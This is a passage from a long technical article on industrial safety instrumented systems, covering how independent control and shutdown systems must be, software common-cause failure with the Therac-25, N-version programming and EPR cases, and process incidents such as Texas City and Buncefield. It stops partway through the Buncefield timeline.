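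Marszal gives the example of two flow transmitters, one for control and one for an alarm, whose separate connections to the same pipe can plug at the same time. A single switch that bypasses several safety devices is another common cause, since somebody may leave it on by mistake and disable them all. The notes to the clause also mention operator screens and the networks that join the two systems.

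Hayes's tank example shows that a common cause of failure can have little to do with the hardware. If the company replaces the tank with a smaller one and nobody corrects the range of the two level transmitters, both will give false readings, even if they use different measuring principles and different people calibrated them. A reviewer would have to compare the transmitters' settings with the current tank to find this error.

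Many companies make these checks in a separate step after the layer of protection analysis. A small group of instrument specialists checks whether each layer's credit is justified in every accident sequence where the analysis relies on that layer.

### How much the control system may count for

A control system can start an accident or help stop one, and IEC 61511 limits how reliable analysts may assume it to be in either role.

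Clause 8.2.2 sets the lowest failure rate that a company may assume when a control-system failure starts the sequence. The limit is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or one in about 11 years, which most companies round to 0.1 a year. In the scale for continuous operation, this is also the highest rate that counts as SIL 1. A company that assumes a lower rate is therefore claiming that an ordinary control loop performs like a SIL 1 safety function, and Marszal says the company then has to design, test and maintain the loop as one.

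In his experience, this sentence attracts more complaints than any other in the standard, and he agrees that the figure is pessimistic for hardware. It implies that a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten failures a year, which is more than happens in real plants. He defends the figure because it also has to allow for staff, who can usually alter an ordinary control loop, or switch it to manual, without the formal review that a change to the SIS would need.

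The clause only prevents analysts from assuming too low a failure rate. It doesn't guarantee that a particular controller fails as rarely as once in ten years, so a controller with no operating record, whether or not it uses AI, needs its own estimate.

When the control system acts as a protection layer, clause 9.3.2 limits its risk reduction factor to 10. Marszal's example is again a fired heater, in which a liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so the SIS shuts off the fuel. Restarting the burner takes time, because operators first have to purge the firebox of gas. Many plants therefore program the control system to detect low flow and turn the burner down to a small flame, and set the SIS to act after a delay. The control function makes the heater safer, and the company may claim a factor of up to 10 for it, but the company also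 has to document the function, test it, control changes to it and protect it from tampering.

Clause 9.3.4 allows an accident sequence at most one such credit for control-system layers if the control system started the sequence, and two if something else did. Suppose the heater's flow control loop fails. The plant has a hot-tube alarm, which reaches the operator through the control system, and the automatic turn-down to a small flame. Only one of these can earn a credit, and it probably couldn't be the turn-down, which tends to use the same flow sensor as the failed loop. If the cause is instead a pump that operators switch by hand in the field, both safeguards may count, for a combined factor of 100.

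The limit of two follows from the parts that the safeguards share. Suppose each one has its own sensor, input and output cards and valve, with a combined PFD of 0.05, and both depend on a processor with a PFD of 0.005. Together they fail with a probability of

0.05² + 0.005 = 0.0075

which is a risk reduction factor of 133. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind gives 0.05³ + 0.005, or 0.0051, and raises the factor only to about 195, because a processor failure disables all three. These values are illustrative, but Marszal reports the same pattern from his own fault trees: two functions that share only a processor can reach 100, and no number of them reaches 1,000.

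Clause 9.3.5 requires the credited layers to be separate enough from each other, and from whatever started the sequence, to justify that credit. Its notes list what to check, from input cards and relays to program databases and engineering tools. They also rule out the common argument that a control system with a backup processor counts as two systems. The backup takes over only when the main processor detects its own failure, so it doesn't start if the main processor computes a wrong output without detecting the error. The two processors also share a backplane (the board they plug into), firmware and the mechanism that switches between them. The processors in a redundant safety computer, by contrast, all do the same work continuously and compare their results.

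### Four ways to arrange the two systems

The rules above apply from sensor to valve, but most of the argument about separation is over the logic solver and what it connects to. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Network | Engineering workstation | Input and output racks | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
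| Interfaced | Separate, with a simple data link between the logic solvers | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Integrated | Shared | Separate or shared | Separate | Separate |
| Common | Shared | Usually shared | Separate modules, sometimes in the same rack | One logic solver, sometimes with separate processors inside it |

In an air-gapped plant, the operator can't see the state of the reactor's trip on the control screen unless somebody installs extra wiring. An interfaced plant sends it to the control system over a serial cable, usually with a protocol that can't pass messages on to other networks. An integrated plant connects the control and safety logic solvers to one network, and may let engineers program both from one computer. In the arrangement called "common", the program that holds the reactor at 10 bar and the program that trips it at 14 bar run in the same controller.

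In 2017 the Association described air gaps as a legacy concept and integrated systems as increasingly widespread, while common systems were still few. DNV GL, a Norwegian-German assurance company, also found that many safety systems on oil and gas installations, once mechanical or isolated, were integrated with process control.

### Five reasons for separation

The Association gives five reasons for separating the control system from the SIS: to reduce failures that affect both, keep the control system easy to change, make the SIS easier to validate and assess, protect it against unauthorised access, and reduce the amount of analysis. The four arrangements achieve these aims to different degrees.

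In air-gapped and interfaced designs, the control and safety systems often come from different suppliers with separate design teams, which gives some assurance against failures that affect both, without anyone having to prove it. In integrated and common designs, one supplier may make both systems. It then has to deliberately make their hardware and software different, and an outside body certifies the result. An integrated design can still put the two controllers in different rooms, so that one fire or failed air conditioner is less likely to disable both, but this isn't possible when both programs run in a single controller.

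Engineers change control programs far more often than safety programs. An integrated system handles these changes about as well as an air-gapped one, since technicians can see which cabinets belong to the SIS and lock them. A shared workstation needs access protection so that an engineer adjusting the reactor's pressure loop can't accidentally alter the trip. Kenexis adds that the standard does not let users of general-purpose controllers as logic solvers leave the engineering interface connected while the process is running, which surprises many of them. In a common system, the control code and the safety code may run in the same processor, so it is harder to keep maintenance on one from affecting the other. The Association suggests at least separating the input and output racks for control from those for safety.

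Validation depends more on who does the work than on how the systems are wired. A single contractor often builds an entire integrated or common system, so the company has to create the separation that hiring two contractors would have provided. The Association recommends separate documents and test procedures for the SIS, preferably separate design teams, and sufficiently independent testers.

The Association judges that the security risk rises with each step of integration. An integrated SIS can sit in its own network zone behind a firewall, whereas a common system has only one zone. Even with an integrated SIS, a shared workstation belongs to both zones and gives an attacker a possible route between them.

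Common systems do worst at limiting the amount of analysis needed. For the other three arrangements, following IEC 61511 covers most of it, with some extra checks on whether different people did the engineering and the testing. For a common system, engineers also have to study whether operation and maintenance can work in practice. Because the control program runs in the safety system's own hardware, clause 11.2.2 also requires engineers to show that the program can't interfere with the trip, or else develop it to the same standard as the trip.

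### The dispute over integrated systems

Some of the arguments for integration are about safety. Hayes argues that operators understand the process better when one display shows all the alarms and actions. After a trip, an integrated system can also stop the pumps and neighbouring equipment more easily. On the reactor, this might mean holding back the unit upstream. Engineers can simulate the whole plant more easily, and a shared controller may detect more of its own faults. The company also saves money because it needs fewer kinds of spare part and trains fewer people on fewer tools.

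Supporters can add that certified diversity is better documented than the diversity of two suppliers. Products from two companies may still use the same chip or software library, while a certifier of an integrated product has at least examined whether its parts are diverse.

But the certificate covers the product as it leaves the factory, not the program that the plant's engineers write for it or the way they maintain it. Suppose one engineer configures both the control loop and the trip on the reactor, believing that the transmitters read from 0 to 20 bar when they read from 0 to 30. Both systems then show two thirds of the true pressure. The controller holds the vessel at 15 bar while its screen shows 10, and a trip set for 14 doesn't act until the pressure reaches 21. This would happen even if the two processors had entirely different designs. Two separate engineers might still make the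 same mistake if they worked from the same wrong data sheet, but each would have a chance to notice it. The products themselves can also have software faults, and Hayes warns that one bug can have the same effect on separate logic solvers.

Hayes reports that most companies and experts accept transmitters shared between the control and safety systems if somebody has analysed them correctly. Opinion on logic solvers remains divided. Some insist on different manufacturers, others accept one manufacturer with separate processors on the same network, and a few would run both control and safety on the same redundant processors. Marszal sees virtually no reason to combine control and safety in one system.

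Separate processors and racks on a shared network can satisfy the standard, provided that the company also keeps the engineering work separate. The common arrangement, which runs the control and safety programs in one controller, makes independence much harder to demonstrate and adds little benefit, because most of the advantages that Hayes lists, including the single display and the coordinated shutdown, need only a shared network.

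Experience offshore suggests that companies do not always do the work that integration requires. SINTEF notes that Norway's regulations themselves demand independence between systems. But its researchers examined offshore installations for the Norwegian regulator, and *Unsatisfactory security systems in use offshore* reported that the requirements for independence and robustness were not satisfactorily met. The same manufacturer increasingly supplied both the control and the safety systems, with the same software and user interface.

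In *Security and Independence of Process Safety and Control Systems*, Onshus and colleagues (2022) describe how the number of connections has grown as companies reduce offshore staff and send more data to land. They conclude that each connection is not necessarily a problem, but that together the connections add complexity and exposure to attack. A company that approves connections one at a time could therefore find each one acceptable and still lose the separation it started with.

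## Why use separate hardware and not only separate software?

A safety program that runs on its own processor in its own cabinet can still fail because of a programming mistake. Programs don't wear out, so if one gives a wrong answer, the mistake was already there when engineers installed it, and it will have the same effect whenever the same conditions return. Some engineers therefore want at least one protective path with no program in it, which rules out a second computer. A pressure switch wired through a relay to the reactor's solenoid valve would qualify.

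### Why copies of a program fail together

A second logic solver that runs the same program repeats its mistakes, as with the mistyped trip limit of 41 bar, so the beta factor for a programming fault is effectively 100%. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that engineers generally accept that hardware wear-out failures are independent, but that the benefit of redundant software depends on how far design faults cause independent failures.

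Suppose the reactor's safety program counts hundredths of a second since its last restart in a 32-bit number. After 497 days the count returns to zero, and a faulty time comparison stops the program from responding to high pressure. Three logic solvers restarted on the same afternoon would all stop responding on the same afternoon, so a two-out-of-three vote couldn't help. A yearly proof test that begins with a restart would never reveal the fault, because the restart resets the count. The fault would first appear when the plant postponed a test long enough for the count to reach 497 days.

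More testing finds some of these faults, but it can't cover everything. A relay circuit with ten on-off inputs and no memory has 1,024 possible input combinations, and a technician could test them all. A program that reads ten transmitters, each with 4,096 possible values, has about 10³⁶ combinations, and more if it remembers earlier readings. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for reviewers, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), engineers can't fully test digital systems, apart from a few relatively simple designs. The guidance lists identical copies of software, identical requirements and unnoticed dependencies between connected systems among the conditions that make redundant equipment vulnerable to a common failure. Its definition of software includes firmware and chips whose logic engineers designed with software tools.

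A designer who accepts this argument can either write a second, different program or add a path that needs no program.

### The Therac-25 and the machine before it

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, it massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable had to move into the beam's path. If the target was not in place, the strong beam reached the patient directly.

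The Therac-20, an earlier model than the Therac-25, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam and kept the beam off if something was wrong. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that the Therac-25 relied largely on software for this protection. The Therac-25's program was developed from that of an even older machine and included routines from the Therac-20 for electron treatment.

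Leveson and Turner reconstruct the fault behind two fatal overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. It was a race, a fault in which the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by habit, then filled in the rest of the prescription. When the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, the keyboard task set a flag to show that data entry was complete.
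2. The treatment task read the mode, loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen. She had done this often enough to be quick.
4. A third task read the corrected mode and moved the turntable to the electron position. The treatment task never went back to read it, so the beam settings were still those for X-rays.

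The screen showed a correct electron treatment and the words "beam ready". The program appears not to have checked whether the turntable position matched the beam settings.

The first Tyler patient was due to receive 180 rads. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to an area about a centimetre across. An interlock stopped the beam after about 0.3 seconds, far too late to prevent the overdose. The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and an underdose, probably because the radiation had saturated the chambers that measured it. The operator, who was used to harmless pauses, pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later.

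The evidence from the older machine, the Therac-20, came from Frank Borger, a physicist at a Chicago radiotherapy centre that used one to train students. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped its breakers, sometimes three times a week. Borger found that certain ways of editing the prescription blew the fuses, and he traced the problem to the same software fault. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

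This is close to a natural experiment. Two machines had the same fault and their operators made the same kind of typing mistake, but the fault harmed nobody on the machine with independent hardware. The comparison covers only one fault on two models, though, and the circuits worked because they monitored the quantity that mattered in this case. The hardware also hid the problem, because those fuses had been blowing since the centre acquired the machine and nobody traced the cause until the Tyler accidents gave Borger a reason to look. Operators who treat each trip of a plant's hardwired backup as a nuisance could miss the same kind of warning.

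AECL's safety estimates for the Therac-25 were badly wrong. Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents* points out that the first safety analysis left out the software, although the machine relied on software for nearly all of its safety. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the machines and wrote to a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. About three months later, the Yakima machine overdosed a patient. The hospital's staff did not suspect the machine, partly because of that letter.

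Leveson and Turner blame poor software engineering and the decision to build a machine that depended on software for safe operation, not just AECL's failure to find this one fault.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming is meant to protect against software errors without relays. Separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority result. If the programs fail independently, two of them should rarely be wrong at once.

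Nancy Leveson, who also investigated the Therac-25 accidents, and John Knight tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in a 1984 experiment. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes 27 programs written by students, nine from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. An earlier experiment had already exposed ambiguities in the specification. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished.

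The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a trusted reference program. Any difference or crash counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed.

Let P be the probability that at least two programs fail on the same case if they fail independently. From the measured failure rates of the 27 programs, P is about 0.000127, which predicts about 127 cases in a million. The usual test compares this with the actual number K over n cases:

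z = (K − n × P) / √(n × P × (1 − P))

A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Here z is about 100.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the total suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and an Irvine program failed on all of them. If those two had been the logic in a pair of reactor trips, with either able to shut the valve, the second program would have added no protection in those cases. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The specification was clear, so the shared mistake came from the students' own geometry.

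The published counts also show that combining different programs reduces failures. If an engineer picks three of the 27 programs at random and counts the trio as failed whenever at least two of them fail on the same case, the average trio fails on about 37 cases in a million. The average single program fails on about 700, so the trio reduces failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the trio would have failed on about one case in a million, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

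Advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of them had misdescribed it. They had already answered several objections in the original paper. Most of the programmers had little experience, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. The programmers' backgrounds varied, and in the preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, but companies were likely to duplicate only the most critical parts of a large system. If unusual events occur every ten minutes, a million of them correspond to about twenty years of operation.

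Other objections are harder to dismiss. The experiment used one task and one programming language, and it imposed no development method, so a stricter process might have removed more of the shared faults. Counting any wrong value among 241 as a failure may also overstate how often wrong answers would win a real vote, because two programs can fail on the same case with different wrong values. Knight and Leveson themselves write that the result may not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming can still be useful if engineers include dependent failures in their calculations. Still, given a z of 100, engineers cannot assume independence without evidence.

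The question is current again because language models have cut the cost of writing extra versions of a program, which used to be a major obstacle. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with generating many programs from one specification. The other obstacle was independence, meaning that the versions need to make different mistakes. There is less reason to expect that if a single model writes them all than there was with 27 students.

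### The EPR and its non-computerised backup

Nuclear regulators faced the same choice with the EPR, a pressurised water reactor designed by the French company AREVA. In the version that AREVA and the electricity company EDF proposed for Britain, a computer-based protection system would shut down the reactor, and a second computer-based system on a different platform would back it up.

In April 2009, Britain's nuclear regulator, then part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), told the two companies that the design looked too complex and that this could prevent its approval (HSE, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture*, 2009). One company had originally developed both platforms, and the two systems were extensively linked. Systems of a lower safety class could send commands to the protection system, such as vetoes and resets, whereas British practice normally allowed communication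 only out of the protection system. The main reactor controls also ran on the same platform as the protection system, so a fault in that platform could both create the need for protection and stop the protection system from responding.

HSE also rejected the reliability figures. The companies claimed a PFD of 10⁻⁵ for the protection system and 10⁻⁴ for its backup, which multiply to 10⁻⁹. Nuclear guidance normally limits a claim for a computer-based system to 10⁻⁴, and the backup was not even in the highest safety class. At Sizewell B, a British reactor with a computerised primary system and a secondary one built from magnetic-core logic, the combined claim for the most frequent faults was 10⁻⁷. The EPR companies were therefore claiming a failure probability a hundred times lower than the Sizewell B figure, even though both of their systems were computerised.

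Regulators distrust such small numbers because supporting them takes so many tests. To support a PFD of p with 95% confidence, a system has to pass about 3/p realistic random tests without a failure. That means 30,000 simulated demands for 10⁻⁴, 300,000 for 10⁻⁵, and three billion for the pair's 10⁻⁹. Engineers can avoid the three billion tests by multiplying the two systems' separate figures, but only if they assume that the systems fail independently, and that assumption failed in the experiment with 27 programs.

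On 2 November 2009, the British, French and Finnish nuclear regulators published a joint position on the EPR reactor. The French regulator's version, ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), says the original design did not comply with the principle of independence because of the "very high degree of complex interconnectivity" between its control and safety systems. The companies agreed to change the architecture, and the regulators allowed the solutions to differ between countries. A year later, MDEP, a programme in which national regulators compare new reactor designs, expanded on the statement in *Design Specific Common Position EPR No1* (2010).

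In Britain, the companies added a hardware-based backup called the Non-Computerised Safety System. HSE had already pointed out that the Finnish EPR, Olkiluoto 3, had a hardware backup, which suggested that one was practicable. The companies also lowered their reliability claims for the computers, limited the protection system to one-way communication with lower-class systems, and added displays and manual controls of the highest safety class. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over the work from HSE's nuclear directorate, concluded that these measures addressed the main concerns about the architecture. But ONR's *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required* (2011) recorded that the companies had committed only to using different technology from the computers and had not yet supplied details of the backup's design.

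No accident at an EPR prompted this change. The case shows what three regulators would accept as evidence, but it provides no measured failure rate for either design. Britain's ONR later assessed another reactor design and again concluded that a hardware-based secondary system provided adequate diversity. The applicant had itself found that its computer platform fell significantly short of the development quality expected for the highest safety class.

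### The American rule on common-cause failure

The NRC has made its requirements more flexible. Under its 1993 policy, if a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing the same function or a different one. In May 2023 the Commission approved the *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*. The applicant must still assess each possible common-cause failure in the digital system, but may use risk estimates to decide how much protection is needed. A diverse means is required only if the failure is significant to risk and the applicant can't show that other measures are adequate.

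The diverse means doesn't have to be hardwired. It may be automatic or manual, and it may be part of a system outside the safety class if that system's quality is good enough. The applicant has to document why the same common cause is unlikely to disable it, so a sufficiently different computer could qualify. The policy also calls for independent and diverse displays and controls in the main control room so that operators can start critical safety functions by hand. An applicant may propose another approach to this requirement if it provides a comparable level of safety.

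The US rules require physical differences more directly for the equipment that the logic operates. One of the general design criteria, which the NRC guidance reproduces, requires two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, based on different design principles, and one of them must use control rods. If a program fault affected the first system's logic, the plant would still have a physically different way to control the reaction, provided the same logic did not operate both systems.

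In November 2026 the NRC proposed a further change for existing plants and gave the public 30 days to comment. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the draft would remove wording that plant owners had read as requiring NRC approval before they could replace a reactor protection system with a digital one. Owners would still have to meet the existing conditions for such changes, and the NRC says its guidance on qualitative assessment is meant to cover common software failures.

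### The case for programmable logic

The NRC has reasons to encourage digital systems. Liu and Ma (2026), of Idaho National Laboratory, expect them to bring significant gains in reliability, monitoring and control, although they also describe common-cause failure and estimating reliability as difficult problems. A relay lacks many of these advantages. Its contacts can weld together and keep the reactor's solenoid valve energised, and the fault stays hidden until a proof test or a real demand for shutdown.

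Suppose, for illustration, that a relay circuit has 0.2 dangerous failures per million hours, all hidden, and technicians test it yearly. Its PFD is about 0.0009. A safety computer with five times as many dangerous failures, which detects 99% of them itself and is repaired within eight hours, has a PFD of about 0.00005. Counting only random hardware failures, the computer's PFD is about 17 times lower.

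If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a program fault blocks the trip on a real demand, the computer's PFD rises to about 0.00105, slightly worse than the relay's. The choice therefore depends mainly on that probability, which nobody can measure well. The relay circuit can have design faults too, such as a wire on the wrong terminal, but if the circuit is small enough, a full test will find such mistakes.

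Relays lose this advantage as the circuit grows. A panel with several hundred relays, plus timers and latches, has too many states to test completely, and after years of modifications its drawings may no longer match its wiring. The safety benefit comes more from simplicity than from the absence of a program. Changes are also slow and expensive. If the reactor makes several products with different pressure limits, somebody has to adjust and check a switch for each one, and may forget. But this difficulty also protects the limit, because no engineer, intruder or AI controller can change it by sending a message over the plant network.

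Different hardware doesn't correct a wrong requirement either. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents came from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and badly handled conditions, and that the Therac-25 was unusual because coding errors were involved. If the reactor's engineers overlook a side reaction that becomes dangerous at 12 bar, a program and a relay that are both set to trip at 14 bar will act too late. To protect against such an error, the second path needs a different measurement or a different way of stopping the process. The EPR companies made one such change by adding a trip signal for high pressure in the hot leg, the pipe that carries heated water out of the reactor vessel. ONR listed it among design changes that it thought would significantly improve safety.

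Buyers also need to check whether "hardware" backups depend on software. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson warned in her article *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Modern pressure transmitters also usually contain a microprocessor. If the reactor's relay gets its signal from the same model of transmitter as the safety computer, one firmware fault can disable both. A mechanical pressure switch avoids this problem, but it drifts without any warning.

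### Which functions can do without a program

A function is suitable for hard wiring if it compares a directly measured quantity with a fixed limit and then takes one fixed action. Simple combinations and delays are also possible. Between relays and programs there are analogue circuits, which add, divide or track voltages without running any code. For the reactor, the choice might look like this:

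| Safety function | Suitable logic |
|---|---|
| Shut off the feed at 14 bar | Pressure switch and relay |
| Shut off the feed if the stirrer stops | Motion switch and relay |
| Trip when any two of three switches open | Relays |
| Keep the feed off until an operator resets the trip | Latching relay |
| Shut off the feed if pressure rises too fast | Analogue circuit or program |
| Shut off the feed if the unreacted material could overheat the vessel after a loss of cooling | Program |
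| Take the process through several intermediate states to a safe one | Usually a program |

The loss-of-cooling function needs a program because no instrument measures the danger directly. The system has to use the past hour's flows and temperatures to estimate how much feed has not yet reacted, then calculate how hot the vessel would become without cooling. Similarly, no instrument in a nuclear plant directly measures the margin before steam insulates the surface of the fuel, so some protection systems calculate it from power, flow, pressure and temperature. A fixed limit on one of these measurements has to allow for the worst values of the others, so it trips the plant earlier than necessary in most conditions.

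The reactor could use both kinds of logic. A safety computer would stop the feed when its heat calculation first shows a problem, while the pressure is still near 10 bar. A pressure switch and relay would stop it at 14 bar if the calculation is wrong or the program has stopped.

The engineers have to keep the relay's setting close to the computer's own pressure limit of 14 bar and accept an occasional spurious trip. They might prefer 14.5 bar, so that the relay never trips before the computer's limit is reached, but this would leave less time to shut down. At 2 bar a minute, the pressure rises from 14.5 to 16 bar in 45 seconds, and the error in the trip setting takes up 6 of those seconds, leaving 39. After ten years of ageing, the transmitter, logic and valve needed about 43 seconds, so a relay trip with similar response times would come about 4 seconds too late.

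## How have shutdown systems failed in process plants?

Relays and programs protect a plant only if somebody specifies the right function, installs it properly and leaves it switched on. Investigators have traced many failures to one of those steps. One count of them is in HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet on why industrial control systems go wrong. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, it analyses 34 incidents and gives each a primary cause:

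| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

In about two thirds of the incidents, then, the main error was made before the equipment went into service. Suppose the specification for the reactor's trip omits a second feed pipe that operators use only during start-up. The trip would close the valves in the main pipe as designed and pass every proof test, but feed would keep flowing through the second pipe.

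The percentages are imprecise because they come from just 34 incidents, including about 15 for specification and two for installation. Even if HSE had picked the incidents at random, the true share for specification could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. The incidents also involve control systems of all kinds, not just shutdown systems. HSE's analysis dates from the first edition in 1995, before IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 existed, though HSE maintains that the findings still apply. The figures are a good reason to review specifications carefully, but they don't predict how a modern SIS will fail.

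### What offshore tests find

Test records give a different view, because they also count the equipment that works. Every year Havtil, the Norwegian regulator for offshore oil and gas, collects the results of periodic tests from the companies that run the installations. Havtil's *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026), the latest main report in a series known as RNNP, includes these results for 2025:

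| Equipment | Tests | Failures | Share of all tests | Average of the facilities' shares | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 33,004 | 42 | 0.13% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 17,386 | 51 | 0.29% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves | 1,316 | 10 | 0.76% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Wellhead valves | 18,101 | 130 | 0.72% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Downhole safety valves | 7,316 | 205 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
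| Blowdown valves | 3,279 | 36 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1% |
| Relief valves | 5,028 | 111 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 4% |

A riser shutdown valve isolates the pipe between a platform and the seabed, a downhole valve shuts the well far below the wellhead, and a blowdown valve releases gas from the plant to lower its pressure. Riser valves failed about six times as often per test as fire detectors, which fits the earlier calculation, where the valve was the weakest part of the reactor's trip. Seven of the ten riser valve failures were in closing tests and the other three were in leak tests, so a company that only checked whether its valves closed would have missed three failures.

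The two percentage columns weight facilities differently. The share of all tests gives most weight to facilities that test a lot, while the average of the facilities' shares counts each facility equally. Riser valves meet the industry norm on the first measure but not on the second. The average facility carried out only 19 riser-valve tests in 2025, so a single failure meant a failure rate above 5%. Nine of the 70 facilities exceeded the norm that year, which could be partly bad luck. But 33 of the 70 exceed it on their long-run average, which luck explains less well.

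The PFD would be about half as large as each of these shares, because it averages over the whole test interval. Havtil points out that a company that tests more often will probably report a lower share of failures, even if its valves are no more reliable. Companies also define a failed relief valve somewhat differently.

Fire-detector tests have fallen from about 58,000 in 2013 to 33,000, and gas-detector tests have fallen by a similar proportion. The companies attribute part of the drop to changes in their test intervals. The share of gas-detector tests that failed also fell over the same period, from 0.67% to 0.29%, although longer intervals should have raised it. The detectors may have improved, or the companies may have changed how they count.

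Maintenance may be a growing problem. In its English summary, Havtil (2026) reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities nearly doubled in 2025, to the highest level since 2015. The backlog of safety-critical work fell somewhat, but several facilities still did not complete that work by the deadlines they had set. A late proof test leaves any hidden failure in place for longer than the PFD calculation assumes.

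### Texas City, 2005

A test programme cannot reveal that a plant lacks a trip it needs. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up. The tower had level instruments and alarms, but no safety function to stop the feed automatically if the liquid rose too high. The explosion and fire that followed killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

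The start-up began at 02:05, after maintenance. According to *Texas City Refinery explosion* (Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues, 2020), the crew followed an unofficial procedure and filled the tower higher than the written procedure allowed. They relied on one level transmitter, which sensed the buoyancy of an object suspended in the liquid. Its reading depended on the liquid's density, and nobody had calibrated it for the liquid in the tower. The operator stopped filling when the transmitter showed 2.7 metres, but the true level was 4 metres.

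Two alarms should have warned the crew before then. The crew ignored the first, at 2.3 metres, because their usual way of starting the unit took the level past it. The second, at 2.4 metres, was faulty.

When the start-up resumed later that morning, the tower kept filling. The transmitter covered only the bottom of the tower. Once liquid had submerged its displacer, any further rise did not change the buoyancy, and the reading depended only on the liquid's density. Liquid becomes less dense as it heats up, so the reading could fall while the tower filled.

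The relief valves eventually opened and sent liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel with a stack open to the air. The drum quickly overfilled, and a CSB digest (2025) describes liquid erupting from the stack like a geyser before it ignited. The tower did not burst, but the liquid released through the valves caused the explosion. All the deaths occurred in and around trailers, some as close as 37 metres to the drum, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (2005).

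An automatic shutdown (a trip) set at 2.5 metres would have stopped the feed that night even if it had used the faulty transmitter, because the reading reached 2.7 metres. But the crew deliberately filled the tower past 2.5 metres. With a trip at that level, they would have had to change their method, get the trip point raised or bypass the trip, so adding one without correcting the start-up procedure might have achieved little. A separate trip at a higher level, with its own sensor, would have been more useful, because it would have let the crew fill the tower as they usually did and still stopped the feed long before the liquid reached the top.

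Opinions about the cause changed as the inquiries went on. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* reports that BP disciplined staff directly responsible for the unit and fired several of them. In October 2005 CSB's investigators said that the unit should not have been started, because its level indicator, level alarm and a control valve were known to be malfunctioning. CSB's final findings, announced in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, extended to much higher levels of the company.

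A separate panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, reviewed BP's American refineries and called on the corporate board to monitor safety closely. It also drew the most direct lesson for shutdown systems, which is that protection should not depend on an operator responding to an alarm, and that overfill protection should be independent of the instruments used for normal monitoring.

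The CSB's 2025 digest links Texas City to a later fire at another refinery that BP ran, near Toledo, Ohio. Two workers died there in 2022 after liquid naphtha overfilled process vessels.

### Buncefield, 2005

Less than nine months after Texas City, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at Buncefield, north of London. This tank did have a separate automatic trip. The COMAH Competent Authority, made up of the two British agencies that jointly regulate major accident hazards, published the official account, *Buncefield*, in 2011, after criminal proceedings ended.

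Tank 912 held up to 6 million litres. An automatic gauge measured the level and showed it on a screen, with three alarms at increasing heights. Above these was an independent high-level switch, meant to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. Petrol began to flow into the tank at 18:50 on Saturday 10 December. The night then went as follows:

| Time on 11 December | Event |
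|---|---|
| 03:05 | The gauge sticks, while the real level keeps rising |
| By 05:37 | Petrol spills from vents in the roof |
| 06:01 | Staff press the fire alarm, which starts a firewater pump, and the vapour explodes |

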